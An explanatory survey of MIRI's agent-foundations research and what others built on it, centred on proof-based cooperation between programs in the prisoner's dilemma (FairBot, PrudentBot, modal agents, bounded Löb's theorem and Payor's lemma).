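# Logical induction and other flagship results of agent foundations, and what was built on them

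## What agent foundations set out to do, and what makes a result an exemplar

Agent foundations is a branch of AI alignment research that seeks mathematical accounts of how an agent should reason and decide. It studies both ideal agents and bounded ones, which have limited computing time and memory, as every real machine does. The program developed mainly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out its technical agenda in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They started from three challenges that anyone building a smarter-than-human system would face: making an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, specifying goals that are beneficial, and ensuring that the agent helps its programmers correct it, since early designs will contain mistakes.

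Four of the agenda's six topics concern reliability, where Soares and Fallenstein saw the most questions that researchers could work on right away.

- Realistic world-models. The classical theory of ideal prediction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, separates the predictor from its environment. A real agent is part of the environment it predicts, and nobody had an equivalent theory for that case.
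- Decision theory. To choose well, an agent has to work out what would happen if it took each action, including actions that its own code guarantees it will not take.
- Logical uncertainty. Someone may know every part of a Rube Goldberg machine and still not know which chute the ball will come out of, because working out the consequences takes too long.
- Vingean reflection, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. An agent that builds a smarter successor cannot foresee the successor's every move, so it needs some more abstract ground for trusting it.
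- Error tolerance. One toy problem asks for preferences under which an agent shuts down when someone presses a button, yet has no incentive to cause or prevent the pressing.
- Value specification. The agent has to learn from data what its operators want, and to notice which questions the data leave open.

Soares and Fallenstein required each topic to allow immediate progress, attract little work from others, bear specifically on alignment, and be unsafe to hand over to an AI system. They left out program verification, which they considered crucial, because an active community was already studying it. They admitted that decision theory and logical uncertainty may look like general AI theory, and that it was unclear whether anyone could solve the problems completely. The first requirement matters for later judgments of tractability, because they chose the problems partly for how readily they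 expected to make progress.

### Unlimited computation first

MIRI (2015) said it finds problems by asking what researchers would still be unable to solve if the challenge were much simpler. Suppose they had a computer the size of Jupiter and wanted only to fill the universe with diamond. For some tasks, such as getting high scores from an indestructible box, a brute-force program is known. It treats every piece of code up to some length as a hypothesis about the box, discards those that conflict with its observations, and takes the actions that the remaining hypotheses predict will score well. This does not work for diamond, because the program can read a predicted score from each hypothesis but has no way to identify what in the hypothesis represents carbon atoms. More hardware would not help, so the missing piece must be conceptual.

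The standard precedent is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because no move follows by necessity from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching the tree of all legal continuations. No computer can finish that search, and a machine didn't beat the world champion until 1997, after several further ideas. But Shannon had shown what kind of work a chess program has to do, and Soares and Fallenstein wanted to do the same for general intelligence. In an idealized problem, researchers assume unlimited computation or other unrealistic resources to isolate the conceptual difficulty, then add the limits back later.

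*Unbounded analysis*, an essay defending the method, describes several of its known hazards. Nobody can run the code, so mistakes that a test would expose may survive. The idealization can also remove the problem that needed explaining. If an agent judges its successor by simulating it exactly, the agent must be larger than the successor, so the question of how to trust something smarter never arises. Or the idealization can move the difficulty into a term of an equation that nobody knows how to compute. Chess may also make the method look more useful than it is. With unlimited computation one can sort a list by trying every ordering, but one learns almost nothing from this about how to sort quickly. Soares and Fallenstein granted that application came before theory in many fields. They argued only that certain theoretical insights should come first where mistakes could kill people.

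### The four results

Four results from 2014 to 2016 became the program's best known.

- Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, showed that programs which can read each other's source code can cooperate safely by searching for proofs about each other.
- Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, proved that a device could exist which answers questions about programs that themselves consult the device.
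- Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, the subject of MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an agent that picks at random from the best few percent of a trusted range of actions instead of taking the best action it can find.
- Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, gave an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and refines them over time, often well ahead of any proof.

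The cooperation result is older than the agenda, and Soares and Fallenstein cited it as a promising lead in decision theory. Logical induction came two years after they listed logical uncertainty as an open problem, and Garrabrant and colleagues called the result a partial solution.

### Exemplars and puzzles

A result can be correct, and even admired, without anyone building on it. Thomas Kuhn called the kind that people do build on an "exemplar", meaning a concrete achievement that serves as the model for a research tradition, such as Lavoisier's use of the balance in chemistry. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he had used "paradigm" for both the achievement and the whole tradition, two senses that Kindi distinguishes in *Kuhn's Paradigms*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* lists three functions of an exemplar: it suggests new puzzles, it suggests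 approaches to them, and it is the standard for judging proposed solutions.

In *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving*, a chapter of the 1962 book, Kuhn counts a problem as a puzzle only if it is assured of having a solution. Jigsaw pieces drawn at random from two different boxes are not a puzzle, and the search for a cure for cancer may not be one either. An exemplar gives researchers reason to expect success, because methods similar to those that solved one problem will probably work on another that resembles it. Kuhn thought scientists have to work out an exemplar further for each new case, much as judges do with a precedent in common law, whereas a student of Latin who has learned *amo, amas, amat* can produce *laudo, laudas, laudat* mechanically.

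Researchers in a field without an exemplar spend much of their energy arguing over fundamentals. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a page by the agent foundations group Dovetail, describes the field as one whose researchers broadly agree on the problems but share no set of concepts or methods for solving them.

### Does the scheme fit a mathematical field?

Kuhn's main cases come from physics, chemistry and astronomy, where observation can settle whether a solution works. In a published dialogue, Alex_Altair and Elizabeth discussed whether the idea of a paradigm also applies to agent foundations. Altair, who works in the field, thought it closer to mathematics than to science. Anyone can measure how fast an apple falls, but no measurement can show that a mathematical definition is the right one, so readers judge it by whether it clears up their confusion.

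Historians of mathematics had argued over Kuhn long before. Michael Crowe proposed ten "laws" of change in mathematics, including one that revolutions never occur in it. Herbert Mehrtens responded in *T. S. Kuhn's theories and mathematics*, where he rejected "revolution" and "crisis" for mathematics but kept the concepts that describe the scientific community. The exemplar seems to belong with the concepts he kept, since it depends on what a community accepts and imitates, and mathematicians can accept and imitate a result without ever overthrowing a theorem.

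Altair offered a similar reply to his own worry. A paradigm might just be a set of methods that people agree solve problems successfully, and a field of mathematics can have that. Early in the twentieth century, mathematicians were trying to define exactly which calculations someone could carry out by following steps. Alan Turing persuaded them with his abstract machine, and later proofs showed that the rival definitions were either equivalent to it or covered less. Shannon's definition of information caught on in much the same way, helped by theorems that were plainly useful for building communication systems.

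Such cases may be rare. One commenter on the forum post *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* argued that people agree far more easily that something now works than that a concept is the right one, and that a new paradigm also requires the method to work on other problems. This last condition is the useful one for agent foundations, because anyone can check whether a later paper reuses a proof technique to get a new theorem, while it is hard for outsiders to establish whether a definition feels right. Altair answered no when asked whether agent foundations had yet reduced anyone's confusion, but that was one practitioner's offhand remark, and the record of later work is better evidence.

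### Questions to ask of each result

Kuhn's account suggests three questions.

1. Did people recognize the result as an achievement? Praise from the authors' own colleagues counts for less here than the opinion of experts with no stake in the program. One source is a set of reviews by twelve anonymous experts, to which Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, replied on MIRI's behalf.
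2. Did it leave further problems that the same technique could solve? A theorem may close a question so completely that nothing follows, or leave open problems that its own methods cannot touch.
3. Did people other than its authors solve any of them? If only the authors can use a technique, it has not yet become a community's model.

The answer to the last question depends on who the other people are. Insiders are MIRI's staff and fellows. Collaborators had already worked or published with them at the time of the work in question, and outsiders had done neither. Paul Christiano, for example, gave the University of California, Berkeley as his affiliation on the reflective oracles paper, but he counts as a collaborator because he had already written the cooperation paper with MIRI researchers. The distinction matters because MIRI's research team had only three people in July 2015, too few to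 form a research tradition by themselves. For the same reason, a lack of outside work may reflect a defect in the result, or only that few people were looking.

Extending a result also differs from citing it. An extension uses the result's definitions, theorems or proof technique to obtain something new. Soares and Fallenstein cited the cooperation result in their agenda but proved nothing further with it. A proof that the same programs cooperate in some other game would be an extension. Citation counts measure attention, which bears on recognition but not on the other two questions.

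### Logical and computational basics

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference. Peano Arithmetic is the standard one for whole numbers. A proof in a formal system is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule, so a computer can check it. For example, if S(n) is the number after n, two axioms of Peano Arithmetic are n + 0 = n and n + S(m) = S(n + m). Then S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0) + 0) = S(S(0)), which proves that 1 + 1 = 2.

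Logicians can assign a number to every formula and every proof, so "there is a proof of φ" can be written as a statement of arithmetic, □φ. By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic proves □φ → φ ("if φ is provable, then φ") only for those φ that it already proves. Let φ be the false statement 0 = 1. Then □φ → φ means that no proof of 0 = 1 exists, so the system is consistent. If Peano Arithmetic could prove that, it would also prove 0 = 1. So if it is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. This is a problem for Vingean reflection, because an agent that relies on such proofs cannot establish that a successor relying on the same proofs is trustworthy.

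Self-reference is often harmless, though it sounds paradoxical. For example, anyone who obeys this instruction prints the whole instruction: `Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"`. Programs can obtain their own source code by the same trick, called quining. The diagonal lemma, a theorem, does the equivalent for formulas.

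A fixed point of a function is an input that the function maps to itself. Fallenstein and colleagues give the example of a program that receives a prediction of its own output, 0 or 1, and then outputs the opposite. Any definite prediction is wrong. If the predictor instead outputs 1 with probability p, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − p. The two probabilities match at p = 0.5, the fixed point of the function 1 − p. Allowing probabilities helps because a continuous function from the interval [0, 1] to itself always has a fixed point, while a function on just the values 0 and 1 may have none. Of the four results, all but quantilization rest on a proof that some fixed point exists.

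A function is computable if some program gives the right answer for every input after finitely many steps. Perfect chess play is computable, but whether an arbitrary program will ever stop is not. Polynomial time is a much stricter requirement, under which the number of steps must stay below some fixed power of the input's length. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes roughly n² steps, while trying every password of n binary digits takes 2ⁿ. For n = 100, multiplication takes about 10,000 steps and the password search takes more than 10³⁰. The logical induction algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues is computable but impractical, and the standard it meets concerns opponents whose strategies run in polynomial time.

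Expected utility is the usual measure of how good an action is. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and the expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome. If utility is simply dollars, a certain $15 is better than a 70 percent chance of $20, which is worth $14, but worse than an 80 percent chance, which is worth $16. An expected utility maximizer takes the action with the highest expected utility, even if its utility function leaves out things its designers care about. MIRI gave the example of a maximizer tasked with making money on the stock market, whose utility function gives no weight to whether it causes a crash.

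## How two programs can cooperate by proving things about each other

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, yet both end up worse off than if neither had. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised puzzles of this form at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. These are the payoffs that Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used, with Row's payoff first:

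| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Row does one point better by defecting either way, and the same is true for Column. Two players who reason like this both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Players who meet repeatedly can sometimes sustain cooperation, but in the one-shot version they play only once.

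In the 1960s Anatol Rapoport discussed an argument for cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma. According to this argument, two perfectly rational players in the same position will reach the same decision, just as two good students given the same sum will get the same answer. They will therefore either both cooperate or both defect, and both prefer mutual cooperation. Douglas Hofstadter called this "superrationality", and it remains controversial. Howard set aside the question of what rational people would do and replaced the players with computer programs, each of which receives the other's source code before it moves. This is now called an open-source game or program game.

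### Cooperating with exact copies

If two programs each choose a move by simulating the other, neither ever produces an answer, because each must simulate the other simulating it. Howard's program instead cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. A program can obtain its own source code by quining, and Howard printed a 37-line BASIC program that recognizes itself. R. Preston McAfee had found the same solution in an unpublished 1984 paper. Later authors call the strategy CliqueBot.

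Howard imagined a tournament with five CliqueBots and five programs that always defect, in which each program plays every other program once. Each defector gets 1 point from each of its nine games, for a total of 9. Each CliqueBot gets 1 point from each of the five defectors and 2 from each of the four other CliqueBots, for a total of 13.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, expressed the same idea in game-theoretic terms. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could get more by submitting a different program while the other player's program stays the same. Two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium because if either player submits a different program, the remaining CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1. Tennenholtz also proved, much more generally, that comparing texts can sustain any outcome of any game in which each player gets at least the payoff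 that the others, acting together, could hold that player to.

CliqueBot's weakness is that it looks only at the text. Howard pointed out that adding a few spaces to one copy of the program would make the two versions defect against each other. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of a changed comment. A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of acceptable opponents, but would have to work out in advance who belongs on it. In *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma*, Nakayama generalized Howard's program to one that also recognizes similar programs. This allows cooperation with more opponents, but still makes it depend on resemblance. Howard saw a real problem in getting a program to cooperate with a wider range of opponents without letting them take advantage of it.

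### FairBot

Barasz and colleagues solved this problem by looking at what the opponent does instead of how its code is written. Their program FairBot searches for a proof in Peano Arithmetic that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. It cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. Against CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, the proof is trivial and FairBot cooperates.

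When FairBot plays against itself, it cooperates, as Vladimir Slepnev showed in an unpublished draft. This case is much less obvious, because FairBot will cooperate only if it can prove that it will cooperate, so mutual defection seems just as consistent as mutual cooperation. The argument is easiest to follow with two separately written versions, FairBot 1 and FairBot 2. Let A be the statement "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B the statement "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". As before, □ means "there is a proof that".

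1. FairBot 2 cooperates if it finds a proof of A. Peano Arithmetic can establish this from the source code, so it proves □A → B.
2. For the same reason, it proves □B → A.
3. Suppose there is a proof of "A and B". It is easy to turn this into a proof of A and a proof of B. By steps 1 and 2, both B and A are then true. Peano Arithmetic can carry out this reasoning too, so it proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
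4. By Löb's theorem, whenever Peano Arithmetic proves □φ → φ, it also proves φ. Taking φ to be "A and B", it proves that both FairBots cooperate.
5. Since there is a proof, both programs find it, and they cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem shows where the proof in step 4 comes from. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence ψ that is equivalent to □ψ → φ, or "if ψ is provable, then φ". Suppose ψ has a proof. Then □ψ → φ has one too. Proofs can be checked mechanically, so □ψ also has a proof, and combining the two gives a proof of φ. Peano Arithmetic can formalize this argument, so it proves □ψ → □φ. Now assume it also proves □φ → φ. Then it proves □ψ → φ, which is equivalent to ψ, so it proves ψ. It therefore proves □ψ as well, and φ follows.

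Gödel had studied a sentence that asserts its own unprovability, and in 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether sentences that assert their own provability are provable. Löb's theorem, which came from answering that question, implies that they all are, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains. "FairBot cooperates with FairBot" is a sentence of this kind.

The result favours cooperation only because FairBot defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) also examines the program with the two actions swapped, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. By Löb's theorem, each program finds the proof it searches for when it plays against itself, so the swapped program defects.

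### Why no opponent can exploit FairBot

A program is unexploitable if no opponent ever defects against it while it cooperates. FairBot cooperates only when Peano Arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with it, so FairBot is unexploitable if Peano Arithmetic is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI Safety* that it is enough for everything Peano Arithmetic proves about the programs' outputs to be true.

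Without the assumption that its proof system is sound, FairBot can be exploited. Consider a FairBot that uses Peano Arithmetic plus the false axiom "Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent". This axiom doesn't lead to a contradiction, because Peano Arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose the opponent cooperates if Peano Arithmetic proves 0 = 1 and defects otherwise. The opponent always defects, but the faulty system proves that it cooperates, so this FairBot cooperates and gets 0. Few mathematicians doubt that Peano Arithmetic is sound, so the assumption is uncontroversial for the original FairBot, but anyone who gives the program a more exotic system has to make the assumption again for that system.

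FairBot also can't prove its own safety in Peano Arithmetic (PA). Against DefectBot, which always defects, FairBot finds no proof of cooperation and defects. But proving that FairBot will defect requires proving that PA has no proof of the false statement "DefectBot cooperates". This amounts to proving that PA is consistent, which PA cannot do. PA+1 can, because it adds the axiom that PA is consistent. PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on.

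### Modal agents

When programs refer to each other, proofs about them quickly get complicated. Barasz and colleagues therefore used provability logic, a small formal language with "true", "false", variables for statements, the usual connectives such as "and" and "not", and □. It has no numbers and can't express "for every program". Robert Solovay proved that this logic captures provability exactly, in the sense that a formula is a theorem of it if and only if Peano Arithmetic proves every arithmetical statement of that form.

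Write X(Z) for "X cooperates with Z". A program X is a modal agent if there is a fixed formula φ such that, for every opponent Z, Peano Arithmetic proves

X(Z) ↔ φ(Z(X), Z(Y₁), …, Z(Yₙ)).

Here Y₁, …, Yₙ are simpler modal agents, and every variable in φ must be inside a □, so X bases its choice entirely on what it can prove about how Z treats X and these simpler agents. An agent of rank 0 considers only how Z treats the agent itself. An agent of higher rank may also consider how Z treats other agents, but only those of lower rank, which rules out circular definitions. FairBot has rank 0, and its formula is FB(Z) ↔ □Z(FB). CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it can treat two programs differently even if they always behave identically, and Barasz and colleagues proved that a modal agent never does this.

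To find the outcome of a match, one substitutes each agent's formula into the other's, which gives a sentence that refers to itself only inside a □. In 1975 Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved that every such sentence has a fixed point, a sentence without the self-reference that satisfies the same equivalence, and that all of its fixed points are provably equivalent. Algorithms can compute this fixed point. Once no self-reference or variables remain, a computer can evaluate the result in polynomial time, according to Arbital's *Provability logic*. So every match between two modal agents is decidable, although no algorithm can predict what arbitrary programs will do. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014), a workshop version by the same six authors, describes their Haskell program for the calculation.

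The calculation can also be done by hand, one level at a time. The levels are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and □S is true at a level exactly when S is true at all lower levels. No level is below 0, so every □S is true there, even "there is a proof that 0 = 1". The agents' actions depend only on statements inside a □, so the lower levels determine what happens at the next one. As the levels go up, a modal agent's behaviour eventually stops changing, as a lemma in *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* shows, and the action it settles on is the one it really takes.

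| Level | FairBot against FairBot | FairBot against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cooperates: there are no lower levels | Cooperates: there are no lower levels |
| 1 | Cooperates: its opponent cooperates at level 0 | Defects: DefectBot defects at level 0 |
| 2 | Cooperates: its opponent cooperates at levels 0 and 1 | Defects: DefectBot defects at levels 0 and 1 |
| 3 and above | Cooperates | Defects |

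The low levels represent imaginary situations in which one of the formal systems is inconsistent. At level 0, Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent and so proves everything, including that DefectBot cooperates. PA+1 excludes level 0, PA+2 also excludes level 1, and so on. FairBot cooperates with itself at every level, so Peano Arithmetic alone can prove that it does. It defects against DefectBot only from level 1 upwards, so proving this requires PA+1.

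### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2 points, although it could safely get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues considered this a flaw, and argued that it looks like a virtue only if one imagines the opponent as a person. Suppose someone with a cold is deciding whether to stay at home. The virus could mutate and put them in hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing an outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot by not mutating, and nobody feels obliged to cooperate in return by going out and infecting their friends.

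PrudentBot, their improved agent, cooperates if two conditions hold:

- Peano Arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

CooperateBot fails the DefectBot test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot passes, but only because the test uses PA+1. If it used Peano Arithmetic, FairBot would fail, since Peano Arithmetic can't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot would fail its own test for the same reason. With PA+1, both pass, and the argument from Löb's theorem then goes through as before. PrudentBot is also unexploitable, because it never cooperates without a proof in Peano Arithmetic that its opponent does. The following table gives the payoff of the program on the left against each opponent:

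| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The reference to DefectBot, or to some other agent, is necessary to tell FairBot and CooperateBot apart. Barasz and colleagues proved that if a modal agent of rank 0 provably cooperates with FairBot, it also cooperates with CooperateBot. Such an agent considers only whether its opponent provably cooperates with it. If the agent provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates in return, just as CooperateBot does, so the agent can't distinguish them.

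### Is any modal agent the best?

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot against all four opponents in the table, but not against every opponent. An agent that cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot will cooperate with FairBot, which gets 2, and defect against PrudentBot, which gets 1. This contradicts Arbital's *Modal combat*, which states that PrudentBot dominates FairBot.

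Barasz and colleagues showed that this problem is general. If two modal agents behave differently against some modal agent, then for either of the two, there is a modal agent that cooperates with it and defects against the other. Hence no modal agent can be the best against every opponent. Their example is TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that it can prove cooperate with DefectBot. No sensible agent cooperates with DefectBot, so all sensible agents lose out against TrollBot.

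They found two more obstacles to defining a best agent. JustBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with FairBot. Against modal agents it behaves like FairBot, so none of them can exploit it. But a program outside that class will always exploit JustBot if it recognizes FairBot's text, cooperates with FairBot and defects against everyone else.

The other obstacle is a family of increasingly cautious agents called WaitFairBot. Each member tries to prove that its opponent cooperates, using one of the stronger systems PA+K, and itself defects at all levels up to K. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will fail to cooperate with WaitFairBot if K is large enough. Barasz and colleagues only sketched the proof because the full version was too long for the paper.

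None of this proves that a useful notion of optimality is impossible. Barasz and colleagues suggested that PrudentBot might be good enough against likely opponents, since agents like TrollBot are unlikely to arise naturally, but they could not make this precise. An unsigned comment at the end of Arbital's page is more pessimistic. Its writer doubts that any deeply useful form of optimality exists here, and sees modal agents as a way to illustrate a few basic concepts, no longer as an essential part of MIRI's research.

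### Limits of the result

The agents cannot run as described. There are infinitely many possible proofs, so a FairBot that plays DefectBot would search forever and never defect. LaVictoire and colleagues avoided this by giving the agents an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a proof exists. A real program has to stop searching at some maximum proof length, and a bounded version of Löb's theorem shows that two such FairBots still cooperate if the maximum is large enough. Even so, with an alphabet of 20 symbols there are more than 10¹³⁰ strings of length 100, so checking them all is infeasible. Other researchers have replaced proof search with simulation, and each program occasionally acts without simulating the other so that the chain of simulations ends.

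To cooperate, two FairBots must also use formal systems that can each prove everything provable in some shared system where Löb's theorem holds, and the shared system must be able to prove that they do. The FairBots can still use different programming languages, and their formal systems can even contradict each other, as PA+1 and the faulty system above do. If FairBot's system can't prove that an opponent will cooperate, FairBot defects, even if the opponent will in fact cooperate.

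Finally, people never play this game. Levine observes that they have only partial access to each other's intentions, through cues such as tone of voice and facial expression, and rely on contracts and audits to make promises credible. Full transparency is a strong assumption for software too. Duclaux and colleagues point out that one AI model may be able to query another without seeing its internal workings. Barasz and colleagues asked whether their theorems imply that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and answered "no, not yet". They claimed to have shown that a more advanced approach to decision theory is possible, but not that it is practical.

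They ended by listing open problems, including optimality, games with more than two players, and games with several outcomes that both players could reasonably aim for. When there are several such outcomes, natural analogues of FairBot and PrudentBot still have to agree on one, and Löb's theorem does not help them choose. They also asked what would change if agents used probabilities instead of proofs. Work on reflective oracles takes a different approach to that question.

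## What others built on proof-based cooperation

FairBot's search for a proof may never end. Andrew Critch solved this problem in 2016, and James Payor and, separately, Colomban Duclaux and collaborators later reworked the same argument, which relies on Löb's theorem. Other researchers kept only the open-source setting, in which programs can read each other's source code, and got cooperation in other ways, mostly by having the programs simulate each other.

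### Löb's theorem with a limit on proof length

Critch was at MIRI when he wrote his proof, and Barasz and colleagues had thanked him for comments on their drafts. People he knew expected a FairBot with a limited search to cooperate with itself, but in the blog post *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* he wrote that he had never seen a satisfactory proof and was a little suspicious, since a claim is sometimes hard to write up because it is false.

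Write □ₖφ for "φ has a proof of at most k symbols". FairBotₖ is FairBot with its search limited to proofs of at most k symbols, so it always stops. But the usual argument no longer works as it stands, because every step that yielded a proof now has to yield a short one. Critch (2016) solved this by reasoning about all limits at once. Let φ[k] be a statement that mentions the number k, such as "FairBotₖ cooperates with its copy". In the form that Duclaux and colleagues use, his theorem is:

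- Suppose the proof system proves that □ₖφ[k] → φ[k] for every k above some number k₁.
- Then there is a number k₂ such that, for every k above k₂, φ[k] has a proof of at most k symbols.

FairBotₖ meets the condition. If there is a proof of at most k symbols that FairBotₖ cooperates with its copy, FairBotₖ will find that proof and cooperate. So two copies cooperate with each other once k is large enough.

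Large limits help because a single general proof of fixed length can cover every limit k. Applying it to a particular k mainly requires writing k down, and one million takes only 20 digits in binary. Since k grows much faster than its number of digits, the whole argument fits within the limit once k is large enough.

Critch left the proof system unspecified but assumed that it can express every computable function, write a number k in roughly log k symbols, use abbreviations, and verify any proof of length ℓ with a second proof whose length is at most proportional to ℓ. The journal version, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019), pairs the theorem with a general criterion for agents that reason about each other's source code. Agents that meet this criterion can cooperate with each other and never cooperate with a defector.

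### An objection and a gap

Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, accepted that Critch's theorem might be true but doubted that it applied to real agents. The axioms of Peano Arithmetic hold for the ordinary whole numbers, but they also hold in "non-standard models", which contain extra numbers larger than every ordinary one. Stevens worried that the threshold for cooperation might be one of these extra numbers, in which case no FairBot with an ordinary limit would reach it.

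This objection seems mistaken. A program that checks strings of symbols one by one runs outside any model, and every string it checks is finite. The threshold k₂ is also an ordinary number, because the theorem that it exists is stated outside the formal system.

The published proof had a gap that nobody reported until July 2026. Levine had asked the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol to audit a list of open problems for his survey, and while checking one of them the model found the gap and proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis on July 28. Levine now tells people to establish "internal domination" before applying the theorem. This presumably means that the proof system must itself prove that the limit outgrows what the argument requires, and that it is not enough for this to be true.

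The conclusion about FairBot still holds. Duclaux and colleagues proved the bounded theorem for one concrete system, Peano Arithmetic with two added symbols for "cooperate" and "defect", and checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. They also replaced Critch's fourth assumption with a weaker statement that they could prove. In their system, the number of symbols needed to verify a proof of length ℓ may grow like ℓ¹⁶. The argument still works because the system only has to verify proofs that are very much shorter than k.

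### Payor's lemma

The usual proof of Löb's theorem relies on a sentence that refers to its own provability. The forum post *Open technical problem* posed the problem of proving the theorem without this sentence, using a proof that refers to itself instead, much as a quine does. Payor, a collaborator who had worked at MIRI, found an argument with no self-reference. His lemma is that if Peano Arithmetic proves □(□x → x) → x, then it proves x.

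1. Logic alone gives x → (□x → x), since a true statement follows from anything.
2. Peano Arithmetic therefore proves that any proof of x can be turned into a proof of □x → x. In symbols, it proves □x → □(□x → x).
3. Together with the assumption, step 2 gives □x → x.
4. Step 3 is now a theorem, and Peano Arithmetic can verify its proof, so it proves □(□x → x).
5. By the assumption, x follows.

Critch applied the lemma to groups of any number of agents in a 2023 forum post. Let x be the statement "everyone cooperates", and suppose each agent cooperates if it finds a proof of □x → x. If such a proof exists, all the agents find it and cooperate, which makes x true. Peano Arithmetic can prove this implication from the agents' source code, so the lemma's assumption holds and everyone cooperates.

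With unlimited proof searches, the lemma doesn't produce any cooperation that Löb's theorem couldn't. By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic proves □x → x only when it proves x, so these agents behave exactly like agents that search for a proof of x directly. This also means nobody can exploit them if Peano Arithmetic is sound.

Payor simplified the proof, which no longer needs the diagonal lemma or the general fact that whatever is provable is provably provable. Establishing that fact for bounded proofs took Duclaux and colleagues about 96,000 of their 159,000 lines of Lean. A bounded version of Payor's lemma might avoid this work, although someone would have to choose the limits on the two nested boxes so that each step still follows.

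### Which bounded programs cooperate?

In 2022 Critch, by then a collaborator, published a set of open problems with Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell. Many of them ask what happens when two particular bounded programs meet. Each of the following programs has a proof limit k:

| Program | Rule |
|---|---|
| DUPOC (FairBotₖ) | Defects unless it proves that its opponent cooperates |
| CUPOD | Cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects |
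| CIMCIC | Cooperates if it proves that its own cooperation implies its opponent's |
| DIMCID | Defects if it proves that its own cooperation implies its opponent's defection |

Duclaux and colleagues, who work mainly at ETH Zürich and count as outsiders, took up several of these problems. They settled DUPOC against CUPOD with a symmetry argument. Swapping the symbols for "cooperate" and "defect" throughout any proof in their system gives another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns DUPOC's source code into CUPOD's and vice versa, so the two programs must take opposite actions when they meet. DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, whatever the limit on proof length. The argument does not use Löb's theorem, but it requires a proof system whose axioms treat the two actions alike. Duclaux and colleagues built theirs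 that way, and a less symmetric system might give another answer.

The analysis of DIMCID does use Löb's theorem, and it corrects an error in the 2022 paper, which had DIMCID cooperating with CooperateBot. Let p be "DIMCID defects" and q be "its opponent defects". DIMCID searches for a proof of "if not p, then q", which is equivalent to "p or q". If p is provable, then so is "p or q", so DIMCID finds a proof and defects. In symbols, □ₖp → p, and the bounded Löb theorem gives p for large k. DIMCID therefore defects against every program, including CooperateBot. This also answers the question of what DUPOC does against DIMCID. DUPOC defects too, because it cannot prove the false statement that DIMCID cooperates.

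PrudentBot is more difficult because it has to prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot. If the opponent is FairBotₖ, PrudentBot must prove that a search through all proofs of length k fails. The search is finite, so such a proof exists, but it may be much longer than k. The original PrudentBot could use PA+1 for this test, but the only way to strengthen a bounded program is to raise its limit on proof length.

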